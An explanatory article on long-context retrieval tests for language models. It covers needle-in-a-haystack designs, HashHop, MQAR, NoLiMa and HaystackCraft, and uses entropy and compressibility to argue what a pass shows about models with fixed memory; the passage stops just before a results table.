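# Compressible and incompressible inputs in long-context retrieval tests

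## How hidden-fact tests are built and what makes an input compressible

A long-context retrieval test measures whether a language model can find one piece of information in a long input. The tester hides a fact (the needle) in a large body of other text (the haystack), gives the model the whole input, and asks for the fact at the end. These tests are usually called needle tests or needle-in-a-haystack tests. Since 2023, developers have used them to support claims about how much text their models can handle. For example, according to its technical report, Qwen3-VL, an Alibaba model that reads images and video, found one inserted frame with 100% accuracy in videos as long as 256,000 tokens and with 99.5% accuracy at a million tokens (quoted in Willison, 2025).

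How much such a score means depends on the rest of the input. If the haystack is repetitive, or the needle looks nothing like its surroundings, a model can discard nearly everything except the needle and still answer correctly.

### The parts of a needle test

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A token of ordinary prose is roughly five characters long, the figure that *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) uses, though this varies with the model and the text. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take in at once. Some widely used models of 2023 had windows of 4,000 tokens, while the newest models mentioned in *Context Rot*, by the database company Chroma, have windows of millions. Each model family splits text differently, so *Needle Threading* advises against directly comparing token counts across models.

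*Needle In A Haystack* (Kamradt, 2023), a public code repository, describes the test in three steps: put a random fact in a long context, ask the model for it, and repeat over many positions and lengths. Testers give the position as a depth, the percentage of the way from the top of the document to the bottom. Kamradt's result slides, *LLM Context Length Testing*, cover 15 depths and 15 lengths for GPT-4, and 35 of each (1,225 combinations) for Claude 2.1. The output is a grid of accuracies that shows where in the document a model starts to miss the fact.

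How the question is asked and how the answer is scored can each decide the result. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's long context prompt hack shows the weirdness of LLMs*, Anthropic raised Claude 2.1's score on out-of-place needles from 27% to 98% by adding one sentence to the prompt. Anthropic explained that training had made the model reluctant to answer when the document gave too little support. The low score was therefore a poor measure of what the model had retained. Kamradt used a second language model to grade answers. Dai, Pechi and colleagues (2024), in *DENIAHL*, reran the same test with a word-overlap score instead, and GPT-3.5 lost marks for rephrasing, even though they found all its answers correct when they read them by hand.

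### Four designs

Mohtashami and Jaggi (2023), in *Landmark Attention*, wrote what people now call the passkey test as a quick check on a new method for extending a model's context length. Their prompt opens with a notice that important information is hidden in irrelevant text and that a quiz will follow. The filler repeats five sentences, beginning "The grass is green. The sky is blue. The sun is yellow." The pass key, a random whole number between 1 and 50,000, appears twice in a row at a random point in the filler. The prompt ends with "What is the pass key?" They ran 50 random prompts at each length and counted an answer as correct if the first whole number in the first 100 generated tokens was the pass key.

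Two months later Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in the Middle*, went the other way and took out the language altogether. Their key-value retrieval test consists of a list of paired UUIDs, which are standard identifiers of 32 hexadecimal digits. One entry from their sample reads:

`"2a8d601d-1d69-4e64-9f90-8ad825a74195": "bb3ba2a5-7de8-434b-a86e-a88bb9fa7289"`

The model gets a list of paired strings, followed by one left-hand string (the key), and must return its partner (the value). The lists held 75, 140 or 300 pairs, with 500 examples of each, and an answer counted if the correct value appeared anywhere in the output. Liu and colleagues removed natural language because models may be more sensitive to some linguistic features than to others, which would make it harder to measure retrieval alone. More importantly here, removing it also makes every pair a possible needle, since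 nothing marks out the right one until the key arrives. The other pairs are all distractors, items that resemble the needle but are not the answer.

Kamradt's test followed in November 2023 and became the one most people mean by "needle in a haystack". The haystack is now real, varied prose: essays by the investor Paul Graham, mostly about start-ups and programming. *The Thorn in a HaizeStack Test for Long-Context Adversarial Robustness* (Haize Labs, 2024) reproduces the original needle, which says that the best thing to do in San Francisco is to "eat a sandwich and sit in Dolores Park on a sunny day". The needle is unrelated to the essays around it.

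Hsieh, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *RULER*, a benchmark from NVIDIA, turned these separate inventions into settings of one generator. The needle takes a fixed form, such as "One of the special magic numbers for long-context is: 12345", where "long-context" is the key and the number is the value. The tester chooses the type of key (word or UUID), the type of value (seven-digit number or UUID) and the haystack (Mohtashami and Jaggi's filler, Graham's essays, or nothing except further needles). RULER also has tasks that go beyond finding a single needle, including tracing chains of variables and counting words. Its retrieval tasks with one correct answer are these:

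| Task | Haystack | Key and value | Earlier test it reproduces |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-NIAH-1 | repetitive filler | word, number | Mohtashami and Jaggi |
| S-NIAH-2 | essays | word, number | Kamradt |
| S-NIAH-3 | essays | word, UUID | none |
| MK-NIAH-1 | essays with three distractors | word, number | none |
| MK-NIAH-2 | distractors only | word, number | an earlier "line retrieval" test |
| MK-NIAH-3 | distractors only | UUID, UUID | Liu and colleagues |

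The S stands for single and MK for multi-key. The numbered names are standard in papers on models with small memories, from *Gated Delta Networks* (2024) to *SWGDN* (November 2026), which reports results on S-NIAH-1 to 3 and the four-key task.

Neighbouring tasks in the set differ in one respect, so a gap in their scores has a fairly clear cause. Essentially only the haystack changes between S-NIAH-1 and S-NIAH-2, and only the value changes between S-NIAH-2 and S-NIAH-3. The prompts always give advance notice of the target, which perhaps they should not. They begin with a statement that special magic numbers (or words, or UUIDs) are hidden in the text and that the model should memorize them. In the tasks with filler or essays, this identifies the type of target before the haystack begins.

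### Entropy and compressibility

Entropy puts a number on how unpredictable something is. If a source produces outcome x with probability p(x), its entropy in bits is

H = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

A fair coin toss has 1 bit of entropy, a random hexadecimal digit has 4 because its 16 values are equally likely, and a letter that the reader can predict with certainty has 0. *Measuring and Analyzing Intelligence via Contextual Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) applies the entropy formula to a language model's next-token probabilities to measure how uncertain the model is after reading a given stretch of text.

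Unlike entropy, which describes a source, compressibility describes a particular input. An input is compressible if a description much shorter than itself reproduces it. Random strings are almost never compressible, because there are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but far fewer short descriptions. Fewer than one string in a thousand can have a description more than ten bits shorter than itself. Dai and colleagues illustrate the contrast with the digit strings "123456789" and "938412675". Both have nine digits, but the first is much easier to remember.

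The passkey filler is a larger example. Its five sentences take 90 characters, so repeating them a thousand times makes 90,000. All of that text can be reproduced from the 90 characters (720 bits at 8 bits each) and an instruction to repeat them a thousand times (about 10 more bits). By contrast, a string of 90,000 random lower-case letters carries log₂ 26, or about 4.7, bits per letter, so describing it takes at least about 423,000 bits on average. It holds nearly 600 times as much information as the filler, although both are the same length.

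English essays are much harder to hold in memory than filler and much easier than random letters. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated the entropy of English at roughly one bit per character by having people guess the next letter of a text. At that rate, 90,000 characters of essay would contain about 90,000 bits. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) repeats the exercise with language models in place of people. It finds structure over much longer ranges than Shannon's data could show, and the share of characters that are almost certain grows with the amount of preceding text.

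Each UUID in Liu and colleagues' test has 128 bits, six of which are fixed by the standard, so 300 pairs contain 600 × 122 = 73,200 random bits. A model could manage with about 46,000, because the first eight digits of each key would nearly always be enough to tell the keys apart. That is still far more than the 16 bits of a pass key. Random strings also take up more tokens per character. Dai and colleagues could not fit 75 of these pairs into 4,096 tokens, so the pairs averaged at most about one and a half characters per token, compared with five for prose. Two inputs of 4,000 tokens can therefore differ greatly in the number of characters they contain, as well as in the amount of information.

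How much a model must store depends on how many different questions could still come, as well as on how compressible the input is. If the needle is recognisable, the model does not have to reproduce the haystack at all. Magic's *100M Token Context Windows* (2024), a post by a start-up that builds coding models, gives the example of two people having coffee in the middle of a novel about whales. The novel is not especially compressible, but a model that notices the odd sentence can keep it and discard the rest. The passkey test has one possible question, which the prompt more or less reveals in advance, while a list of 300 UUID pairs has 300, all equally likely.

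### A growing cache and a fixed state

Whether any of this makes a test harder depends on how the model stores its input. A transformer, the design behind most large language models, computes a set of vectors for every token it reads and keeps them in an attention cache. Each time it produces a new token, it compares that token with every entry in the cache and uses the entries that match. Researchers call this the KV cache, for "keys" and "values", which are vectors inside the model and are unrelated to key-value retrieval tests. A transformer that keeps an entry for every token is a full-attention model.

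The cache grows in proportion to the input. *KV Cache Compression, But What Must We Give in Return* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the cache size for one open model as 0.91 GB at 4,000 tokens and 22.8 GB at 100,000. Magic calculates that Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, would need 51 terabytes for 100 million tokens. That is about half a megabyte per token, while 17 bits are enough to identify which of the model's roughly 128,000 possible tokens it was. So if a full-attention model fails on random strings, lack of storage is not the reason.

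Fixed-memory models work differently. This group includes recurrent networks, state-space models such as Mamba, and linear-attention models, and all of them squeeze the input into a state whose size never changes. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *StateX*, write the update for a typical linear-attention model as

Sₜ = Fₜ Sₜ₋₁ + kₜᵀ vₜ.

The state S is a matrix. For each new token, the model computes a key vector k and a value vector v and adds their product to S, while F fades the existing contents. To recall something, the model multiplies S by a query vector q. Ignoring the fading, the result is the sum of all the stored values, each weighted by how closely its key matches q. If one key matches and the others point in unrelated directions, the model retrieves the right value without interference from the others. If many keys overlap, the result is a blend of their values. At most d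 keys with d components can avoid overlapping entirely, so overlap increases as items accumulate.

Shen and colleagues give the state sizes of two such models, each with about 1.3 billion parameters, as 12.6 million and 25.0 million numbers. At 16 bits per number, the smaller state holds about 200 million bits, thousands of times what 300 UUID pairs contain. Overlap between stored items probably causes errors long before the state runs out of room, so a lack of capacity alone may not explain why these models fail on random strings. Still, Shen and colleagues cite extensive evidence that larger states are associated with better recall, so size does matter in practice.

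The question comes last, so a fixed-memory model has to decide what to keep before it knows what will be asked. A full-attention model can put off that decision until it sees the question. Mohtashami and Jaggi objected that memory schemes that compress the past choose what to discard without knowing what later text will require. Repetitive filler and recognisable needles remove most of the fixed-memory model's disadvantage, since they make it obvious from the start what to keep. Many real systems fall somewhere between the two types, because hybrid models mix both kinds of layer and various methods shrink a transformer's cache by deleting or rounding its entries.

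### What a pass is evidence of

Psychologists use the term construct validity for the degree to which a test score reflects the ability the test is meant to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that a capability is a construct, which can't be measured directly the way height can, and traces the idea to work by Cronbach and Meehl in 1955. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) divides construct validity into parts, three of which are relevant to needle tests. Content validity is the degree to which the task covers all the important aspects of the ability. Convergent validity is the degree to which scores agree with those on other tests of the same ability, and discriminant validity is the degree to which they differ from scores on tests of other abilities.

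Papers on fixed-memory models show that one score can be interpreted in different ways. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) describes the RULER needle tasks as tests of retention, control of interference, storage of high-entropy values and discrimination between keys. The earlier *Gated Delta Networks* noted that with the repeated text in S-NIAH-1 "models memorize minimal information", and treated the task as a test of long-term retention. That label is reasonable, since some models can't keep one small item intact across thousands of tokens. But this ability is much narrower than using a long input, which is what people outside the field tend to think the score measures. Chroma complains that near-perfect needle results lead people to assume that a model performs evenly across long-context tasks.

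A model may pass a hidden-fact test because it can use a long input, or only because that particular input was easy to hold. Magic proposed building inputs from random strings, as in its HashHop test, so that a model can neither compress the text nor spot the needle early. Another approach is to test with natural text and realistic questions, because that is what people give to models. Hsieh and colleagues say that their own test, RULER, should not take precedence over more realistic tests. The most modest approach is to keep the plain needle test as a minimum check, where a failure is informative and a pass only justifies further testing.

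## The case for testing with random strings

Magic made its proposal in August 2024, in the post that announced LTM-2-mini, a model with a window of 100 million tokens, enough for about 750 novels or 10 million lines of code. The company argued that the tests then in use could not distinguish such a model from a far cheaper one with a small fixed memory, because both could pass. Its two complaints apply to different tests.

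### Two ways to give the needle away

One complaint was about recognisable needles, like the two people having coffee in the whale novel. Magic added that such needles make retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) look better than it is. In RAG, a search program picks out a few passages and the language model reads only those.

Magic's other complaint was about the tests of induction in the papers that introduced H3 and Mamba, two state-space models. Induction here means finding an earlier occurrence of something and repeating what followed it. The model reads a sequence of random tokens that contains a special marker. The marker appears again at the end, and the model has to give the token that followed it the first time. Because the marker is the same in training, the model can learn to wait for it, store one token and ignore everything else, so it needs the same amount of storage at any sequence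 length. Magic compared this to knowing which exam question will come up before starting to study.

These induction tests already use a random haystack, so an incompressible haystack doesn't make a test hard if the model can identify the relevant part in advance.

Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, tested the effect of knowing the question before reading the string. They trained small models to find a short sequence of tokens in a random string and give the tokens that followed it. The training strings had at most 30 tokens. When the sequence to look for came after the string, transformers lost only a little accuracy on strings of up to 100 tokens, while the fixed-memory models did poorly on anything longer than they had trained on. When the sequence came before the string, the fixed-memory models were perfect at the longer lengths too, and beat two of the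 transformer variants. The strings were equally random in both versions, but a model that already knows the question can check each token as it arrives and discard whatever doesn't match.

### HashHop step by step

Magic's own test, HashHop, uses random strings of letters, which it calls hashes. The tester pairs them up and writes one pair per line:

`YOJVrdjK → WKPUyWON`

In the simplest version, the model then gets one of the left-hand strings and must return its partner. This is Liu and colleagues' key-value retrieval task with letters in place of UUIDs. Magic's test also has chains, an idea Magic took from RULER. In a chain, the right-hand string of one pair is the left-hand string of another, so Hash 1 leads to Hash 2, Hash 2 to Hash 3, and so on. Each link is called a hop. The tester shuffles all the pairs before putting them in the prompt, because otherwise the model could read a chain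 off consecutive lines. Magic included chains because programs contain them, for instance when one variable takes its value from another.

The model can answer a chain question in two ways. It can write out every intermediate hash, so that each step is a one-hop lookup from the hash it has just written. In the harder variant, it goes directly from Hash 1 to Hash 6, so it must make all the jumps internally before it starts to answer. The harder variant needs more computation but the same amount of storage.

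Magic's *HashHop Long Context Evaluation* (2024), the public code for the test, lets the tester choose the size of the input, the number of hops, the length of the hashes and whether the model writes out the intermediate ones. It generates worked answers for training as well as answer keys for scoring. Training matters here because Magic didn't give HashHop to a general-purpose model. It trained its model on hashes first, and got these results:

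| Input length in tokens | One to six hops, all written out | Two hops, middle hash skipped |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 to 32 million | 100% | 100% |
| 50 million | 95% | 95% |
| 100 million | 85–95%, depending on the number of hops | 80% |

Every figure is a multiple of five, which suggests about 20 questions per setting, though it could be rounding. With 20 questions, scores of 95% and 85% differ by only two answers. Performance got worse when the model had to skip through three or more hops, but Magic gave no figures for that case.

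These scores show what the architecture can do on a task it was trained on, but they are much weaker evidence of what a working coding model would retain. Magic also trained a separate prototype on code edits, which was several orders of magnitude smaller than the leading models of the time. The only evidence Magic gave for this prototype was two demonstrations, in which it built a calculator in an unfamiliar interface framework and added a password-strength meter to an existing program. Magic gave no recall figures for code.

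### Counting the bits

A count for an input of 100,000 tokens gives an idea of how much more information HashHop contains than other needle tests do.

A retrieval test might hide a seven-digit number in repetitive filler. If the filler sentences and the wording around the number are always the same, only four details vary: the number (24 bits), its position among 100,000 tokens (17 bits), the length of the filler (17 bits), and a key word from a list of 100,000 (17 bits). The entire input can therefore be described in 75 bits, and the model needs only the number's 24 bits to answer the question.

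A language model's average prediction loss gives an estimate of how much information prose carries. The loss is the number of nats (about 1.44 bits each) per token needed to encode the text using the model's predictions. In *Zoology* (2023), Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues trained a range of small models on a large mixed collection of text, and most had losses of about 2.3 to 2.5 nats per token. At 2.5 nats, 100,000 tokens carry about 360,000 bits. Better models lower the estimate. In Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), the best open models and the company's own need about 0.4 bits per byte for recent research papers. At five one-byte characters per token, that is about 200,000 bits for 100,000 tokens.

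In Magic's printed example, each hash has eight letters, and each letter is one of 52 (upper and lower case). A pair therefore carries

16 × log₂ 52 ≈ 91 bits.

Each pair takes up one line of 20 characters, counting the arrow, the spaces and the line break. The HashHop code uses an estimate of three characters per token, so 100,000 tokens are 300,000 characters. That is enough for 15,000 pairs, which hold about 1.4 million bits.

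| Input of 100,000 tokens | Bits needed to reproduce it |
|---|---|
| Repetitive filler with a seven-digit number | under 100, beyond the fixed sentences |
| Prose, at 2.5 nats per token | about 360,000 |
| Prose, at 0.4 bits per byte | about 200,000 |
| HashHop pairs | about 1.4 million |

The figure for HashHop is probably too high, because a tokenizer with a vocabulary the size of Llama 3.1's could not average three random letters per token. The 52 letters form 140,608 possible three-letter combinations, which is more than the number of tokens in that vocabulary. At two characters per token, the figure drops to about 900,000 bits. Longer hashes make little difference. The 16-letter strings in Magic's code example result in fewer pairs, but the total is still about 1.5 million bits at three characters per token.

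A much more important assumption is that any pair may be asked for. With a recognisable needle, a model could pass the test by keeping only a few dozen bits, however many bits the essay contains. HashHop doesn't require the full 1.4 million bits either, because the model needs only enough of each left-hand string to tell it from the others, as with the UUID pairs. It must keep the right-hand strings whole because the answer has to be exact, and these total 15,000 × 45.6, or about 684,000 bits.

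By the same arithmetic, Magic's hardware claim is physically possible. The company said that LTM-2-mini needs only a small fraction of one H100's 80 gigabytes of memory for 100 million tokens. A hash list of that length contains about 1.4 billion bits, or 170 megabytes, roughly 0.2% of the chip's memory.

Magic's business is code, which is very compressible. In the company's 2026 measurements, private code that the models had not seen in training takes about 0.2 bits per byte, compared with about 4.6 bits per character for a hash list. HashHop therefore requires more than 20 times as much storage per character as exact recall of a codebase, at least for a model that compresses code as well as the best predictors do. HashHop remains useful as a stress test, but a model could fail it and still have enough memory for the work Magic has in mind.

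### Why a small memory must fail

The advantage of random strings is that a simple proof sets a limit on what a small memory can do with them. Suppose a model's memory has B bits. It then has at most 2ᴮ possible states. Once the input has ended, the model's output depends only on that state and on its parameters, which are the same for every input. If two different strings leave the memory in the same state, the model gives the same output for both, and that output can be a correct copy of only one of them. So the model can correctly reproduce at most 2ᴮ strings. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits. If n is larger than B, some of them must fail, and the chance of success on a random string is at most

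2ᴮ / 2ⁿ = 2ᴮ⁻ⁿ.

A memory one bit too small fails at least half the time, and one ten bits too small succeeds less than once in a thousand tries. Choosing outputs at random doesn't help, because it only averages over fixed choices with the same limit.

Jelassi and colleagues prove that a model with |S| possible states has an error of at least 1 − |S|/Dᴸ when copying a random string of L tokens from an alphabet of D. The bound holds for any number of parameters and any amount of computation per token, so a bigger or better-trained model can't get around it unless its state grows too. They also show that a two-layer transformer can copy random strings almost perfectly, and that its width need grow only with the logarithm of the length, although its cache grows in proportion to the length.

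HashHop has a single question at the end, so the proof needs one more step. Suppose we made 15,000 copies of the model's memory just after it read the list, and asked each copy for the partner of a different left-hand string. If the model could answer any question correctly, someone who had the left-hand strings could recover all the right-hand ones, so the memory must hold the 684,000 bits counted above. A model with a smaller memory must get some questions wrong, but one with room for half the pairs could store those and score about 50%. If the tester only ever asked about ten marked pairs, 456 bits would be enough, however long the list.

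Most real models are far from this limit, including the two whose state sizes Shen and colleagues reported. Jelassi and colleagues' largest Mamba models failed to copy texts that would have fit in the models' states.

Jelassi and colleagues' experiments with shuffled text bear more directly on compressibility. They tested pretrained Pythia models (transformers) and Mamba models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. Each model was given a passage of web text twice, followed by the passage's first word, and had to write the passage out a third time. Shuffling the words lowered accuracy for both kinds of model, but more for Mamba, and at a length of 300 even the largest Mamba model got no passage right. They take this as a sign that a model with a fixed state does worse when the input is harder to compress. That is probably part of the explanation, but the transformers had room for every token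 and still did worse on shuffled text, so shuffling must also lower accuracy for reasons unrelated to storage. With random letters instead, the Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters was almost perfect, while the Mamba models still did poorly.

### Multi-query associative recall

Eight months before Magic's post, Arora and colleagues had found that an easy recall test missed a weakness that mattered on ordinary text. They were studying gated-convolution models, which replace attention with filters that need less computation. These models could solve the standard recall test perfectly at most lengths, yet they predicted real text less well than transformers did. To find the cause, Arora and colleagues picked out every token that completed a two-token phrase that had appeared earlier in the same text and was rare in the training data. If an article has mentioned Tim Rice, for example, a model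 should be able to predict "Rice" when it next reads "Tim". Such tokens made up 6.4% of the text and accounted for an average of 82% of the gap in prediction. On these tokens, a transformer with 70 million parameters beat a gated-convolution model with 1.4 billion.

The old test missed this because it had one question per input, always at the end, and a vocabulary of no more than about 50 tokens. Arora and colleagues replaced it with multi-query associative recall (MQAR). By their definition, the model must check at every position whether the current token has occurred before, and if so, output the token that followed it. In their example the input begins with five pairs:

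A 4 B 3 C 6 F 1 E 2

The letters A, C, F, E and B then come up again, and the correct outputs are 4, 6, 1, 2 and 3.

Arora and colleagues generated random inputs by splitting a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens into 4,096 possible keys and 4,096 possible values, then matching each key with a random value. They put some of the pairs at the start of each sequence and repeated each of those keys once later. The distances between repetitions followed a power law, as they do in real text, where most repetitions come within 100 tokens. In sequences of 64 to 512 tokens, small attention models solved the task at every length with vectors of 64 numbers. Gated-convolution models needed vectors about as long as the sequence to get above 90% accuracy. For recurrent models, Arora and colleagues proved that, below a certain width, the memory has to grow in proportion to the input, much as the counting argument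 suggests.

This is better evidence for Magic's general point than anything in Magic's own post, because it links a failure on random pairs to a measurable loss on natural text. However, MQAR is a much smaller task than HashHop, and each of its keys and values is a single token carrying 12 bits. *Memory by Design* (2026), which compares several fixed-memory designs, still uses the same generator, and its largest training setting has 64 pairs in 256 tokens. Those pairs hold about 1,500 bits, roughly a thousandth of what a HashHop input of 100,000 tokens holds. MQAR therefore tests whether a model can keep many associations apart, but hardly tests how much it can store.

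### Passing HashHop without a long-context model

Random strings stop a model from guessing what it can discard, but they are also easy to search for. A program that looks for exact matches of a hash will find every relevant line and nothing else. The same program can miss a relevant passage in prose, because the passage may share no words with the question.

Alonso and Millidge, in *Reaching 1B context length with RAG*, took advantage of this at the AI company Zyphra. Their system cuts the input into chunks and records keyword statistics for each, which requires only an ordinary processor. It then links chunks that share a hash and ranks them by how closely they connect to the hash in the question, using a method similar to the one Google first used to rank web pages. It sends the 65 highest-ranked items, a few thousand tokens in all, to gpt-4o-mini, a small general-purpose model from OpenAI,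 which writes out the chain.

A plain keyword search failed on questions with more than one hop because it found only the pairs containing the starting hash. The graph version was close to perfect up to a billion tokens, ten times Magic's longest input. Alonso and Millidge used only 15 to 40 questions at lengths from 100 million tokens up, so their lead over Magic's 85–95% at 100 million could be partly luck. But the method clearly works, even though the language model is given only a small fraction of the input. Magic had complained that ordinary needle tests make RAG look successful, but HashHop does too if the search program can follow links.

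*Reverse Engineering a $500M Mystery* (2026), posted in January on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, describes an even simpler solution. A normal tokenizer breaks each hash into several pieces, which the model must match in order. The post's solver instead treats every hash as one token and assigns it a random vector of 128 numbers. Random vectors of that size are usually close to perpendicular. If all of them have length 1, the right key scores exactly 1 against the query, while the best wrong key out of a million would typically score a little under 0.5. The solver divides the scores by 0.001 before applying the usual attention formula, so practically all the weight falls on the right key. It got 100% at every length from 1,000 to 10 million tokens, with no training. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a general-purpose Google model from 2024, scored 96% at 10,000 tokens, 77% at 100,000 and 4% at a million.

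This solver is in effect a lookup table. The hard part of the task for a language model is recognising a string spread over several tokens, and the special tokenizer does that before the attention step begins. One reader said that an ordinary text search would probably do as well, and the author agreed.

The post also describes a trained memory module with 165 million parameters that applies the same technique to code search by making each function name a single token. It always found the right function among 2,000, but among 20,000 it found 70% by exact name and 67% by description. Perfect recall of random strings evidently didn't carry over to names that programmers choose, many of which resemble one another.

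HashHop scores are easier to interpret when they compare two versions of the same model. Yan, Zheng and colleagues (2024) made such a comparison in *RecurFormer*, after replacing 90% of the attention heads in Llama2-7B, an open model from Meta, with Mamba layers. They gave each version the first hash of a chain and measured what share of the chain it completed before its first mistake. The original averaged 0.894, and the modified version averaged 0.839 with a cache about 90% smaller. Neither version had a search program or a special tokenizer, so it is reasonable to attribute the small difference to the change in architecture and the accompanying retraining.

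No such comparison exists for LTM-2-mini, which Magic never released. In a September 2026 post, Magic says it trained a small long-context model in late 2024, but its attempts to scale up kept failing, so it has since worked on making pretraining stable and efficient. It now calls its long-context work "quite mature" and plans to train agents that keep learning from their context after release. The post reports prediction losses and mathematics scores but no new results on HashHop or any other long-context test, and the model is still to come.

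## The case for natural text, and for keeping the plain test as a minimum check

People who want tests built from natural text object to HashHop mainly because a plain text search can solve it. A lawyer who asks about late delivery may need a clause on "failure to perform by the agreed date", which matching strings won't find.

Supporters of natural text also point out that real documents are redundant. A contract names its parties many times, and a reader who forgets one sentence can often work out its content from the rest. Srikumar, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Haystack*, doubt that needle tests are valid for recall in natural text, because these tests usually omit the context that would normally surround the target phrase. They tested recall on US court opinions instead. If redundancy is normal, a system that keeps the gist of a document and discards the exact wording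 may be working as it should, but a random-string test would penalise it.

### Removing the shared words

Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues (2025), in *NoLiMa*, measured how much existing tests depend on literal matching by calculating the share of the question's words that also appear in the text it is about. The share was 0.91 for Kamradt's test and 0.57 for RULER's single-needle tasks. It was 0.81 for RULER's question-answering task, which uses real documents, so natural text doesn't prevent literal matching by itself. In NoLiMa, the benchmark they built to avoid the problem, the share is 0.07.

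Like Kamradt's test, NoLiMa hides one sentence (the needle) in a long text, but only general knowledge connects the needle to the question. One needle reads "Actually, Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House." The question is which character has been to Dresden, where the opera house stands. In a harder version, the question is about Saxony, the German state that contains Dresden, so the model has to make two connections. The test has 58 pairs of questions and needles.

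The haystacks consist of short snippets from ten books, joined in random order. Modarressi and colleagues removed anything that might compete with the needle, using a word-similarity model, a language model and their own reading. They put each needle at 26 positions in each of five haystacks, which makes 7,540 tests at each length. Each model also has a base score, which uses its best result on each pair at 250, 500 and 1,000 tokens. A model that doesn't know where the opera house is will have a low base score, so a drop from that score at greater lengths has some other cause.

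| Model | Base score | 1,000 tokens | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.3% | 98.1% | 89.2% | 69.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 97.3% | 94.2% | 72.1% | 42.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 92.6% | 86.4% | 63.9% | 48.2% |
| Command R+ | 90.9% | 77.0% | 39.5% | 7.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.6% | 85.4% | 61.7% | 29.8% |

At 32,000 tokens, ten of the twelve models tested had lost at least half their base score, although their developers advertised windows of 128,000 tokens or more. All twelve date from 2024, so these scores are weak evidence about current models.

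A comparison within one model is likely to be more reliable. At 32,000 tokens, Llama 3.3 70B scored 98.5% when the question named the opera house, 56.2% when the model had to make one connection, and 25.9% when it had to make two. When Modarressi and colleagues listed four characters to choose from, one of them correct, the scores on the two harder kinds of question rose to 93.1% and 87.2%.

The needle was therefore available to the model, but the question gave it no matching word to look for. NoLiMa measures whether a model can find what it has retained without a string to match. It is a poor measure of how much the model retains, which HashHop is meant to test. Asking Llama 3.3 70B to reason step by step raised its two-connection score only from 25.9% to 34.3%. OpenAI's o1, which is trained to reason before answering, fell from 99.9% to 31.1% on the ten hardest pairs.

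Distance from the question doesn't explain the decline either. In another experiment, Modarressi and colleagues placed needles only in the last 2,000 tokens and lengthened the text before them, so the needles stayed equally close to the question. Scores on two-connection questions still fell as the total length grew.

NoLiMa's haystacks are less natural than they sound, because they are made of shuffled snippets with the near misses removed. Near misses can lower scores sharply. When Modarressi and colleagues added one irrelevant sentence containing the question's key word, the longest input at which GPT-4o kept 85% of its base score fell from 8,000 tokens to 1,000. *UNREAL* (2026) similarly reports that passages a retrieval method selects as relevant lower NoLiMa scores more than the same number of random passages.

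### Haystacks that a search program would build

*Haystack Engineering* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2025) fills the entire haystack with near misses. Its benchmark, HaystackCraft, draws on the nearly seven million articles of English Wikipedia and has 500 questions, four-fifths of which require facts from two to four articles. One question asks which continent contains the country that Luahoko belongs to, so the model must first find out that Luahoko is in Tonga.

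For each question, a search program ranks all the articles by relevance. The tester includes the articles needed for the answer, then adds the highest-ranked remaining articles until the input reaches the chosen length. This input resembles what a language model receives in a RAG system. The score is F1, which measures word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one on a scale of 0 to 100. The table gives results for a search program that ranks articles by similarity of meaning.

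| Model | No distractors | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 76.0 | 73.7 | 67.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 71.6 | 70.3 | 63.5 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 70.2 | 62.7 | 60.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.7 | 55.5 | 49.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.7 | 54.4 | 25.9 |

Two models with the same score on short inputs can evidently score very differently on long ones. How the tester builds the haystack also has a large effect. For 11 of the 12 models, searching by meaning produced harder distractors in larger haystacks than searching by shared words. Re-ranking the results by the links between articles made the task easier. When the search combined words and meaning, re-ranking raised Llama 3.1 70B's score at 128,000 tokens from 25.1 to 36.2. The order of the articles matters too. Gemma 3 27B scored 49.0 with the articles in order of relevance, but averaged 34.7 when Li and colleagues shuffled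 them.

They also tested 100 of the questions over several rounds. In each round the model reads a haystack, summarises what it has found and rewrites the question for the next search. At 128,000 tokens, GPT-5's score fell from 71.7 with one round to 65.5 with three, and GPT-5 mini's fell from 70.1 to 37.9. But GPT-5 mini scored only 39.6 in three rounds with no distractors at all, so long inputs explain almost none of its drop. Li and colleagues' examples show it rewriting open questions as yes-or-no questions and then answering those. In another example, GPT-5 gave a full date where the question asked only for a year, which lowers an F1 score.

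Realism makes the scores harder to interpret. A low score on HaystackCraft may result from distraction, weak reasoning, a badly rewritten question or strict scoring, and the total doesn't show which. Models can also answer some of the questions from memory, which they can't do when the answer is a random string.

### Keeping the gist

The best case for keeping only the gist comes from Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*. They compare a long input to a first lecture in machine learning: years later, a student has forgotten the lecturer's first word but still benefits from the intuition. Their model, TTT-E2E, is a transformer whose attention reaches back only 8,000 tokens. To carry information from further back, it goes on training while it reads. After every 1,000 tokens it adjusts some of its own weights:

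Wᵢ = Wᵢ₋₁ − η ∇L(Wᵢ₋₁).

Here L is the model's average prediction loss on the latest 1,000 tokens, ∇L is the direction of change in the weights W that would increase that loss fastest, and η sets the size of the step. The number of weights never changes, so this is a fixed-memory model. The starting weights are trained beforehand so that these updates work well.

Tandon and colleagues trained models with three billion parameters and tested them on books the models had not seen. TTT-E2E predicted the text better than a full-attention transformer of the same size at every length up to 128,000 tokens, and it processed the longest inputs 2.7 times as fast. Mamba 2 and Gated DeltaNet, two other fixed-memory designs, performed worse relative to full attention as the inputs grew.

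The needle tests gave very different results. The table shows the share of correct answers on S-NIAH-1, which hides a number in repetitive filler, and S-NIAH-3, which hides a UUID in essays. The first row is the 8,000-token window divided by the input length.

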